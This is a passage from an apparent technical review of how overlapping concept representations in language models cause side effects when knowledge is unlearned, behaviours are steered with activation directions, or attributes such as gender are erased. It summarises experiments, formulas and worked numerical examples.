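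*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), a study of language models, has a similar limitation. It scores facts by how strongly they connect to other facts. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily (average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After a form of gradient ascent, they were less likely to retain these facts than poorly connected ones (−0.14 to −0.25), presumably because removing each fact also damaged the parameters it shared with others. This fits the second link, but the correlations are weak, and the researchers meant to remove all the facts they tested.

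Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) changed the algorithm instead. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, they erased 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and World War II, from two language models. They took an existing unlearning method, RMU, and added a step that subtracts the concept's components from the vectors of a few related tokens. With RMU alone, Google's Gemma-2-2B still answered 43% of multiple-choice questions about the erased concept correctly, along with 72% of questions on similar subjects. With the extra step, accuracy fell to 30% on the erased concept, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 81% on similar subjects. A more precise method can therefore avoid some of the damage. But both methods started from the same model, so the comparison doesn't show how the damage depends on the model's entanglement.

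### Six models trained on the same articles

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and changed the model. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. They used Wikipedia's topic classifier to divide the articles into three domains. The forget set was biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The adjacent domain covered medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The retain set was everything else, including history, geography and culture.

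They varied the separation between biology and the rest using selective gradient masking, a training method from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each weight needs, and every example can change every weight. Selective gradient masking restricts which weights each example can change.

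The researchers first set aside a small biology subnetwork in each of the model's 16 layers. It contained one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They then treated the training examples in three ways:

- For a biology article, the model made its predictions as usual, but the researchers set the gradients of all weights outside the subnetwork to zero. Only the subnetwork learned from the article.
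- For a random 10% of the other articles, they switched the subnetwork off while the model made its predictions. The rest of the model had to learn to predict this text without it.
- For the remaining 90% of the other articles, they trained the whole model normally.

The original method ends by deleting the subnetwork, which removes the target knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues kept the subnetwork because they wanted only the separation. They also varied how much of the training used masking. One model had none, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps.

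They checked the separation with three measures. They averaged the final-layer activations over the tokens of each passage in a sample of 1,024 and scaled each average to length one, so that each domain became a cloud of points. The first measure was Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score. For the second, maximum mean discrepancy, they transformed the points so that differences in the clouds' shapes also counted, then took the squared distance between the two averages. For the third, the sliced Wasserstein distance, they projected both clouds onto 512 random lines and calculated how far the points of one would have to move along each line to match the other.

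All three showed biology becoming more separate from the retain set as masking increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models fell into two groups of three. Biology also separated from the adjacent domain, by about two-thirds as much. The retain set and the adjacent domain drifted apart by a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retain set, although the masking treated them alike and should have left them equally close. This is probably because medical and chemical articles contain some unlabelled biology.

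### Damage at equal forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without telling the algorithms how the models had been trained.

Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology while lowering it on the retain set. It multiplies each biology token's contribution by p^0.1, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.63, so the method puts somewhat more weight on tokens the model predicts well.

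Weight divergence regularization trains the model on the retain set while pushing its weights as far as possible from their original values. The loss uses no biology text, so the model's knowledge of biology degrades because nothing in training preserves it.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes one layer's activations on biology text towards random directions, while keeping that layer's activations on retained text close to their original values. It changes only the MLP weights in that layer and the two before it.

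The researchers tried four to six settings per method, each with five random seeds, and compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. This rise reduces the typical probability of the correct token by about a third.

Under weighted gradient ascent, loss on the retain set rose about a quarter as much in the three more separated models as in the model trained without masking. The frontiers formed the same two groups as the separation measures. The ratio was about the same under RMU, but RMU raised every model's retain loss very little, about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularization did, so the absolute difference was tiny. The trend also had an exception, as the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones.

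Under weight divergence regularization, the retain cost was only about 1.3 times lower, and the models' standard errors overlapped. The small difference makes sense if separation helps mainly when a method can selectively affect the target knowledge, because this method pushes all the weights away from their starting values, whether or not they are related to biology.

The adjacent domain was a harder test because it is closer to biology and none of the methods used its articles to limit the damage. Weighted gradient ascent again did about 4 times less harm to the more separated models. With weight divergence regularization, the averages were in the expected order but the error ranges overlapped, and with RMU there was no clear order. Wybitul and colleagues think the differences may be too small to detect at this scale. For a developer, this domain may matter more than the retain set, since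 the second link concerns damage to related understanding.

### How far the result supports the two links

This is the most direct evidence for the second link. Every model learned from the same articles and went through the same unlearning procedures, so neither the difficulty of the forget set nor the precision of the algorithm can explain the differences. But the experiment was small, with only one model at each level of masking. The five seeds capture variation in the unlearning but not in training, so chance differences between training runs could explain the exception at 20%. The models also fell into two groups, so the evidence is closer to a comparison of low and high separation than to a comparison of six increasing levels.

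Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. The most obvious other change is where the model stores its knowledge of biology. Masking moves this knowledge into a few chosen weights, and switching those weights off for some of the other articles trains the model to do without them. Gradient ascent could then mostly change weights in this subnetwork, where damage hardly affects anything else. This counts as disentanglement under the researchers' definition, which includes shared parameters as well as shared representations. But it doesn't show whether separating the activations would help if biology still shared its weights with other knowledge. Training a model with a direct penalty on overlapping activations, and no subnetwork, would help answer this.

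The experiment does not test the first link, because biology made up 3.7% of the tokens for every model. That share is also not especially low. Krishnan and colleagues varied frequency, and their results complicate the view that rare knowledge is harder to remove. They trained models with 20 million to 210 million parameters on invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others. They then made the models unlearn facts, such as a person's employer, by training on questions about them. In the smallest model, accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for both frequent and infrequent biographies. But when the model was given the start of a biography to complete, it still did about 20 percentage points better on the frequent ones. Infrequent facts were also easier to remove from OLMo-7B.

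These comparisons measure how much of the target knowledge survives, but the claim about rare concepts is about damage to everything else. A fact that a model has barely learned could be easy to remove, yet removing it could still damage related knowledge. Nobody has yet combined the two designs by varying a subject's frequency, measuring its entanglement, and comparing the damage once the same amount has been forgotten.

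Biology is also a body of knowledge, found mostly in articles about biology. If toxicity differs from this kind of knowledge in the way O'Brien and colleagues propose, masking might separate toxicity less well than biology. The result gives some reason to expect a similar effect for social concepts, but doesn't demonstrate one.

In a study of image generators, *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) define a concept's entanglement κ as the share of its region of activation space that other concepts also occupy. Under certain assumptions, they prove that erasing a concept must shift the activations for other concepts by at least κ(1 − ε)/L on average, where ε is the highest remaining chance of producing the concept and L reflects how sharply the images respond to changes in activations. None of the thirteen unlearning methods they tested combined strong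 erasure with good preservation of related concepts. With the most aggressive method, STEREO, the score for preserving related concepts, which starts at 100, fell to 32 after erasing "castle" (κ ≈ 0.27) and to 2 after erasing "dog" (κ ≈ 0.89). For five further concepts, the relationship between entanglement and preservation was weaker, with rank correlations between −0.2 and −0.7 depending on the method. Some of the damage from erasing "dog" also follows from what the words mean, because the related concepts include "puppy" and "labrador", which a generator that has truly lost the concept of a dog should not be able to draw.

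### Training for separation when labels are incomplete

If separation makes later unlearning less harmful, developers could train models for separation from the start. The main obstacle is that they would need to know which texts contain the target. With perfect labels they could filter those texts out, so the case for selective gradient masking depends largely on how well it works when many labels are missing.

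In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the more general technique behind selective gradient masking. They found that knowledge from unlabelled text also collected in the part of the network set aside for it, an effect they call absorption. In their explanation, the labelled examples first create useful features in that part of the network. These features then also help the model predict related unlabelled text. The smaller prediction errors on that text weaken the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same features.

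In one experiment, the researchers restricted the learning from a single token, "California", to one of the numbers in the model's activations. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had never singled out. A second experiment supports the middle step of the explanation. It used an alternative design, DEMix, in which the part set aside for the target is inactive on unlabelled text, so it can't reduce the errors there. Absorption did not occur.

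Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks out of the subnetwork meant to hold it. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target for removal, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after the researchers deleted the Spanish subnetwork, it predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By that measure, less than 1% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish text also produced much larger relative gradients in the Spanish subnetwork than English text did, as absorption predicts. The difference between the two languages was much smaller in the weights outside the subnetwork, so gradient size is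 only part of the explanation.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method at a larger scale. They added a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a subject's modules should remove the model's knowledge of that subject. With labels on only half the data, an 800-million-parameter model with the modules removed had the same loss on the removed subjects as an ordinary model, trained on everything, had after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data matched the ordinary model at 85%, so filtering left much more of the knowledge behind. Each subject made up only about 0.25% of the training text, although the researchers sampled it three or four times as often as that share implies. With complete labels, the method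 stayed close to data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues suggest that absorption explains the advantage with missing labels, but they did not test this directly.

The method has drawbacks. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%, measured in computing power. Cloud and colleagues found that performance on retained text worsened in proportion to the amount of data they routed. Developers also have to decide in advance which subjects they might want to remove. Roland and colleagues separated up to 20 story topics in a small model, but *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) points out that giving every source of text its own module is impractical when there could be millions.

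Missing labels are also unlikely to be random in practice. Cloud and colleagues hid labels at random in their main test, but a toxicity classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of text, such as polite insults. One result suggests that absorption can compensate for such gaps. In a 700-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". They deleted the chosen part, briefly retrained the model on general text, and then retrained it on two virology examples. Its loss was still 0.17 higher than before on virology text, even excluding those 20 tokens, but only 0.03 higher on general text. It is unknown whether routing labelled slurs would capture polite insults in the same way.

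Absorption could also draw in too much. Cloud and colleagues warn that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it, as do Roland and colleagues. Medicine and chemistry drifted in Wybitul and colleagues' models, which suggests how this might happen to neighbouring subjects. If a developer set aside part of a model for toxicity, the model might also come to use that part for news reports about racism and advice for victims of abuse. Suppressing it could then weaken the model's ability to recognise abuse.

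## Steering experiments: what else changes when one behaviour is pushed

Unlike unlearning, steering does not change a model's weights, so researchers can steer the same model at several strengths and measure its other behaviour each time. These experiments clearly show that steering has side effects, but it is harder to tell whether overlap between concept directions causes them, because a badly estimated direction or too strong a push can do similar damage.

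### Adding, removing and restricting a direction

The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the activation h:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes away from the concept. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, so an unbiased text gets the same push as a heavily biased one.

Projection removes only the component that is already there. For a direction of length one, the result is

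h′ = h − (h · d)d

Projection sets the reading along the direction to 0, but 0 is not always a normal reading. Suppose biased texts have a reading of 5 and unbiased texts have an average reading of 2. A reading of 0 could then be almost as unusual for the model as 5. A variant of projection then adds 2d to bring the reading to the average for unbiased texts.

Conditional steering leaves most inputs unchanged. It compares the prompt's activations with a stored vector and applies one of the operations above only if their cosine similarity passes a threshold.

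### An early study of bias features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure side effects systematically. The researchers took 29 directions related to social bias and politics from a sparse autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, and added each one at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU changed relatively little for all 29 directions at strengths between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply beyond that range.

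Side effects appeared even within the safe range. One direction, which the researchers labelled "gender bias awareness", responded to discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13% on BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model chooses stereotyped answers. Anthropic notes that the texts that activate a direction do not determine the effect of adding it.

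Steering with a direction for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering with a direction specifically about immigration increased it by only 3.9%.

Some broad effects were beneficial. Adding either a neutrality direction or a multiple-perspectives direction reduced bias on all nine social dimensions in BBQ. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives direction lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, but the overall bias score by only about 3%. A developer who wanted to change only the model's treatment of age would count the other reductions as side effects, so whether a side effect is harmful depends partly on the goal.

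The measurements were noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers. They steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, so some changes may reflect a different reading of the question.

Later work found problems that such tests can miss. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. One hypothesis is that fine-tuning confines activations to fewer directions and so entangles unrelated behaviours. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an automated search for differences between an original model and an altered one. In one altered model, the search found promotional content and occasional hate speech that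 hardly registered in scores based on a single answer token, so multiple-choice tests can understate an intervention's side effects.

### Side effects across 18 datasets

In *SteeringSafety*, a much broader test, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and measured the results on 18 datasets. These cover bias, hallucination (false or unsupported statements), reasoning, honesty, moral judgement, political views, and social behaviours such as flattering the user.

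They define two measures. Let y be the unsteered model's score on a dataset and y′ the steered model's score, both between 0 and 1. Effectiveness is the average over the datasets for the target behaviour of

(y′ − y) / (1 − y)

and entanglement is calculated over all the other datasets:

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²)

If steering raises the target score from 0.80 to 0.85, it closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so effectiveness is 0.25. If one of two other scores falls by 0.10 and the other rises by 0.02, entanglement is about 0.07. Because the changes are squared before they are averaged, large changes count for more, and an improvement counts as much as a loss of the same size.

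"Entanglement" here means drift in behaviour, not overlap between directions. A high value shows that other behaviours changed, but it doesn't show why.

The table shows the drift, in percentage points, when the researchers steered against bias or hallucination. The figures in brackets are the share of the squared drift that came from harmful changes. Political views are left out because neither direction of change counts as harmful.

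| Other behaviour | Steering against bias | Steering against hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 3.4 (93%) | 6.9 (90%) |
| Social behaviours | 3.7 (67%) | 4.2 (62%) |
| Honesty and common misconceptions | 3.1 (76%) | 3.1 (61%) |
| Bias | – | 2.9 (83%) |
| Hallucination | 2.2 (52%) | – |
| Reasoning | 0.8 (85%) | 1.1 (91%) |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.7 (87%) | 0.8 (70%) |

The side effects were small in absolute terms, but so were the benefits. Steering against bias always closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score. For a model that starts at 0.85, closing 20% of the gap would mean a gain of three points, about as large as the drift in moral judgement. Reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who checked only reasoning would conclude that steering had almost no side effects.

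These results also exclude the most disruptive settings, because the researchers discarded any that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against hallucination became more effective, but the drift often more than doubled.

Steering sometimes shifted the models' political choices a lot. The researchers asked each model to agree with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning opinion and recorded the change in the share of left-leaning choices. Steering against hallucination shifted this share by as much as 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Steering that targeted answers contradicting a supplied text moved Gemma left and Llama right. Llama often failed to give a valid answer to the political questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities it gave the two options, which can shift without changing the text a user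 reads.

The side effects also depended on the method. In Llama, CAA and PCA reduced unsupported claims about the world by similar amounts when applied with the same strength at nearby layers (16 and 14, respectively). However, the model contradicted supplied texts more often with CAA and less often with PCA. CAA takes the difference between average activations on multiple-choice questions, while PCA uses the main axis along which the activations vary, and the two methods change different tokens. Since the model and the target were the same, the model's arrangement of concepts cannot fully explain the difference, so the extracted direction and the way it was applied must also matter.

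No method was best in every case. For bias, a method called LAT gained about eight units of effectiveness per unit of drift in Qwen and seven in Gemma, but only 1.4 in Llama.

Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may cause the drift, but they say their findings do not depend on this hypothesis. Testing it would require finding the overlapping components behind a particular side effect and showing that the steering direction contains them.

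### Steering only on selected inputs

Conditional steering intervenes only on inputs related to the target, which should prevent many side effects if most inputs are unrelated. Siu and colleagues found that, for hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added only a little drift. Exceptions included Llama, which became much more biased and less accurate in moral judgement after conditional steering against contradicting supplied texts.

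Conditional steering worked less well for bias. The threshold had to separate questions about bias from ordinary instructions, but the two were so similar that ordinary instructions often triggered steering. In Qwen, conditional steering that reduced one kind of bias, reliance on stereotypes, could increase another, agreement with toxic statements about social groups.

Steering only when a condition is met also doesn't remove the overlap between directions while steering is active. If the directions for aggression and fear overlap, a model steered only on violent texts will still misjudge fear in those texts, which may be the ones where a developer needs it to understand what is happening.

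### Overlap that reflects meaning

If overlap causes side effects, the angles between directions should predict which behaviours change. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this with their 28 semantic directions. They moved a word's input vector along one direction by 35% of the vector's length, restored the original length, and prompted the model to choose which of two opposite words was more associated with the changed word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind".

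The side effects grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest Gemma-3 model, they averaged about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. They were smaller in the larger models but followed the same pattern. Much of this overlap probably reflects meaning, because the cosines also match the associations people reported in a survey. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that earlier studies, including Anthropic's, were wrong to treat side effects as essentially random.

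This explanation fits some of Anthropic's results. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together in American politics, so the model may well have learned related directions for them. Anthropic suggested that correlations between concepts might explain the result.

This explanation fits the drift in *SteeringSafety* less well. Models trained on broadly similar text should learn similar associations between accuracy and politics, yet Gemma and Llama moved in opposite directions. In another experiment, Siu and colleagues steered Llama towards better moral judgement. The best method improved it by 21 percentage points, but two of the most successful methods also made the model more biased. If the overlap reflected how people connect morality and prejudice, bias should have decreased. Accidental overlap or poorly estimated directions are more plausible explanations here.

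Kozlowski and colleagues' experiment was also simpler than ordinary steering. It changed one word before the first layer, while most methods change activations in the middle of the network, often at every token. When Ong and colleagues steered in the usual way, cosines predicted side effects only weakly. Overlap may therefore predict how a model judges a single word much better than how it behaves over a whole answer.

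### How whitening changes the overlap

Whitening rescales the whole space to reduce overlap. It multiplies every vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how much they vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. Afterwards, the token vectors vary equally in all directions.

Suppose token vectors have two coordinates, and the first represents general goodness and varies twice as much as the second. Let the direction for kindness be (2, 1) and the direction for beauty be (2, −1). Their cosine is 0.6 because both have a large goodness component. Whitening halves the first coordinate, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1). These are at right angles, so a push towards kindness no longer makes a word seem more beautiful.

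However, whitening changes what the directions mean. Goodness accounted for 80% of the squared length of the kindness direction before whitening and 50% afterwards. People treat kindness as a form of goodness, which may be why the model's placement of words matched human ratings less closely after Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the vectors.

Whitening does not reduce every overlap either. In the same example, the directions (2, 1) and (1, −2) are at right angles before whitening but have a cosine of about −0.5 afterwards. Whitening helps mainly with pairs of directions that share a component along which the token vectors vary a lot.

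For aggression, a whitened direction would probably contain less general negativity. Steering away from it might then do less harm to sad or critical writing, but could miss hostility expressed mainly through negative tone. The case for whitening is stronger when the overlap has nothing to do with meaning, as with the shared drift in the output vectors of rare tokens. Whitening would shrink that drift if the drift accounts for much of the variation between vectors.

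### Badly estimated directions

A steering direction is an estimate, and an error in it can look like overlap between concepts in the model. Suppose the true directions for aggression and politics are at right angles, but all the aggressive examples used for the estimate come from political arguments. The estimated aggression direction might then have a cosine of 0.8 with the true aggression direction and 0.6 with the true politics direction. A step of size 2 along it changes the reading for aggression by 1.6 and the reading for politics by 1.2, although the model represents the two concepts separately. Anyone who computed the cosine between the estimated direction and the politics direction would get 0.6 and wrongly attribute the overlap to the model.

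If the same error pointed in a random direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the step would typically change the politics reading by only about 0.02. Random noise may reduce the general quality of the text, but it is unlikely to cause a large shift in one particular belief, as a systematic error in the examples could.

Braun studied why steering works for some behaviours and fails for others. He extracted directions for 36 behaviours from Llama 2-7B-Chat, using pairs of answers in which one showed the behaviour and the other did not. Most directions stabilised with about 150 pairs, reaching a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the direction from 500 pairs, so a shortage of examples does not explain most failures.

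Steering depended on how consistently the pairs pointed the same way. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, most pairs differed in a similar direction, and activations with and without the behaviour formed separate groups. For the hardest behaviours, the pairs differed in scattered directions, and steering pushed some answers the wrong way. Braun concludes that a single direction describes such behaviours poorly. More examples of the same kind would make the average more precise, but not a better description of the behaviour.

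He also extracted directions with seven types of prompt. The directions differed noticeably but steered the target behaviour about equally well. Their cosine similarities with other concepts could therefore differ too, so we learn little about side effects by testing only the target behaviour.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor of successful steering was a signal-to-noise ratio:

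‖μ‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

Here μ is the difference between the average activations with and without the behaviour. The ratio is high when the two groups of activations are far apart compared with the spread within each. It correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the model's answers.

To find out what the ratio measures, they generated artificial activations from directions they had chosen. The ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the extracted direction and the true one, but only −0.01 with the largest overlap between any two true directions. In this setting, clear separation between the groups was a sign that the direction was well estimated, but it gave no information about how much the concepts overlapped. The same may be true of the higher accuracy of toxicity probes in the models that Li and colleagues trained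 with added 4chan text.

Neither Braun nor Bhattarai and Alhanai measured side effects, so their results show only that the way a direction is estimated affects how well it steers the target behaviour. A simple check would be to extract the direction several times, using examples on different subjects. Side effects that come from the choice of examples should change between extractions, while those caused by real overlap between the concepts should persist.

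Rarity could increase side effects by making a concept's direction harder to estimate or by making it overlap more with other concepts' directions. None of the steering studies in this section measured how often the steered concept appeared in the model's training data, so they do not test whether rarity has either effect. Researchers could start by applying the same steering method to many concepts in a model with open training data, then comparing the side effects with each concept's frequency, its cosine similarity to other concepts, and its signal-to-noise ratio.

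### Steering anger and aggression

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) gives an example of how suppressing hostility might interfere with understanding it. The researchers subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added five times the difference to the model's activations at layer 6. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with "you are the best person in my life". The tone changed as intended, but the continuation did not make sense as a reason for hatred.

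In *SEDATE*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing comprehension. They looked for neurons that respond to aggression in seven languages by comparing how often each neuron was active on harmful and harmless text. Their harmful text came from a question-answering dataset, so "aggression" here means dangerous content more than hostility between people.

While the model writes, the method monitors the average activation of these neurons. If it rises above a level that harmless text almost never reaches, the method weakens the neurons and adds a direction towards harmless text. If the activation stays high for too long, a fixed refusal replaces the whole answer. In English, the method reduced the share of unsafe answers that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave by 51 percentage points.

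Scores on tests of mathematics, logical inference and question answering changed by less than a quarter of a point, but summaries of news articles got worse in some models. On a 100-point measure of similarity to reference summaries, Aya's score fell from 29.8 to 24.6 and the instruction-trained Llama's from 24.7 to 20.3, while the Qwen models' scores barely changed. Basu and colleagues suggest that the scores may have fallen because articles about violence or crime activated the aggression neurons.

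If so, conditional steering failed on text that requires a model to understand aggression without taking part in it. But the score could have dropped even if the model understood the articles just as well, because the method may have replaced some summaries with refusals or made the model leave out violent details it had understood. Separate results for violent and peaceful articles, along with questions about their content, would help distinguish these possibilities.

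Measurements inside the models raise a similar concern. In both Mistral models, the selected neurons were more active on harmful text than on harmless text before steering, but almost equally active on both afterwards. The method therefore suppressed its target, but the average activity of these neurons no longer distinguished the two kinds of text, although other neurons may still have done so.

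In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) found that adding an anger direction made Llama-3.1-8B more toxic and less likely to correct false claims in questions. The anger direction had little effect on measures of bias and made the model somewhat more careful with private information, perhaps because its answers became shorter and it refused more often.

The damage to the text depended heavily on which layers they added the direction to. For emotions in general, using directions from the same dataset, steering two middle layers produced the intended emotion in 75% of answers, with a fluency score of 4.3 out of 5. Steering every layer, with a smaller push at each, produced it in 70% of answers but cut fluency to 1.6. A developer who tried only the second setting might conclude that emotions are too entangled with fluent writing to control, when the choice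 of layers caused most of the damage.

In one test, the researchers had the model complete ambiguous situations. They wanted to know whether steering worked, so they counted an interpretation that matched the steered emotion as a success. The same shift would be a side effect for a developer who needs an accurate reading of a tense but harmless conversation.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing a model towards joy left its writing fluent, while pushing it towards anger, the opposite way along the same axis, produced incoherent text full of garbled profanity. Reversing a direction does not change its absolute cosines with other concepts, so this measure of overlap cannot explain the difference. The push towards anger may have moved activations into a region the model rarely encountered during training, perhaps because angry text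 is less common, but the experiment did not test this.

None of these studies checks whether a model steered away from hostility can still follow a conflict in a story. A suitable test would use questions about who threatened whom, why a character was angry, and whether an apology was sincere, along with equally difficult questions about peaceful scenes. If accuracy fell only on the hostile scenes, the steering would have damaged the model's understanding of conflict. A similar fall on both would suggest general damage.

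## Concept erasure: removing gender when it is correlated with profession

Concept erasure aims to make a concept unreadable from a model's activations, whereas steering can change the model's behaviour while leaving the concept easy to read. Researchers often test erasure on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. They erase gender from the activations, then check how well a classifier can still predict profession. Some professions in the dataset are mostly male and others mostly female, so removing gender can also remove information about profession, even if the model stores the two separately. Researchers therefore need to account for this correlation before attributing lost accuracy to overlapping directions.

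### What debiasing left in word vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) made an influential early attempt at concept erasure in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They used pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a gender direction in word vectors, then subtracted the component along this direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse" and "programmer". Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

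Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the bias remained after debiasing. Words that had been biased towards the same gender still lay close together, so "nurse" kept neighbours such as "receptionist". A classifier trained on some of these words could predict which gender others had been biased towards. The direction from "he" to "she" had captured only part of what words stereotyped as the same gender have in common.

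### When no linear probe can work

A later method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe to predict gender, removes the direction the probe relies on, and repeats until new probes fail, which can take many rounds. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used this method to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common category.

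Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every group. If the averages for women and men differ, a probe can use the direction between them. If they are the same, every linear reading also has the same average for both groups. The readings may still vary within each group, but under the usual loss functions this variation can only make a probe's predictions worse than a constant guess.

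Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

h′ = h − W⁻¹ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, W is the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2), and P projects onto the whitened difference between the two groups' averages. For gender, LEACE removes one dimension. The guarantee covers only linear probes and holds exactly only on the data used to calculate μ, W and P.

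### A worked example

Suppose a model stores gender and profession along perpendicular directions. The first number in each activation is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the second is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Of 50 women, 40 are nurses, and of 50 men, 40 are surgeons.

Deleting the first number, g, doesn't erase gender, because the profession reading, p, still averages 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. Anyone who guesses that nurses are women and surgeons are men will be right 80% of the time. To make the averages equal, LEACE also has to change p, so it replaces (g, p) with (0, p − 0.6g).

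| Group | People | Profession reading before | Profession reading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Female surgeons | 10 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Male nurses | 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Male surgeons | 40 | −1 | −0.4 |

Women and men now both have an average reading of 0, but the average difference between nurses and surgeons has shrunk from 2 to 1.28, or 64% of its original size. In general, the remaining share is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two labels, here 0.6. Under simple projection, a cosine of 0.6 between two directions had the same effect, but here the directions are at right angles and the loss comes entirely from the correlation between the labels in the data.

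A classifier that labels positive readings as nurses still classifies everyone correctly. But if the profession readings also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy falls from about 98% before erasure to 83% after it. Almost all the errors involve people in the profession typical of their gender. For example, the classifier recognises 79% of female nurses but nearly all male nurses. Retraining the classifier would not help, because zero is already the best threshold.

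### A limit that holds for any model

Erasure has also created a gap between men and women within each profession, with women's profession readings now 1.2 lower than men's. Someone who knows that a person is a nurse can therefore tell their gender from the profession reading.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose a linear reading differs by d between nurses and surgeons and is the same for women and men within each profession. Because the share of nurses is 60 percentage points higher among women, the overall averages for women and men must differ by 0.6d. Making these averages equal requires either removing the profession signal or introducing a gender difference within at least one profession. The same trade-off applies to nonlinear erasure. If the erased activations are independent of gender but still carry information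 about profession, they must also carry information about gender once the profession is known. The proofs don't depend on the angle between directions, so the limit applies to every model.

This may explain a result for BERT. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from its activations on biographies, a profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often the classifier recognised women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose again to 0.158. Gender differences that remained within professions could explain the rise.

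He and colleagues tested their theory on image models. In one set of chest X-rays, the task was to recognise a collapsed lung, and they erased information about whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Before erasure, a linear classifier scored a random image with a collapsed lung higher than a random image without one 91% of the time. LEACE reduced this to 73%. Treated cases had been easier to detect than untreated ones but became harder to detect, as female nurses did in the example.

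They also erased facial attributes from photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes and four models. Most of the loss in linear classifiers came from comparing people who differed in the erased attribute. A formula based on the labels and measurements made before erasure explained 92–96% of the variation in this part of the loss. The formula used no measure of overlap between directions. Nonlinear classifiers lost much less, because LEACE leaves information they can still use.

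### Overlap added by the model

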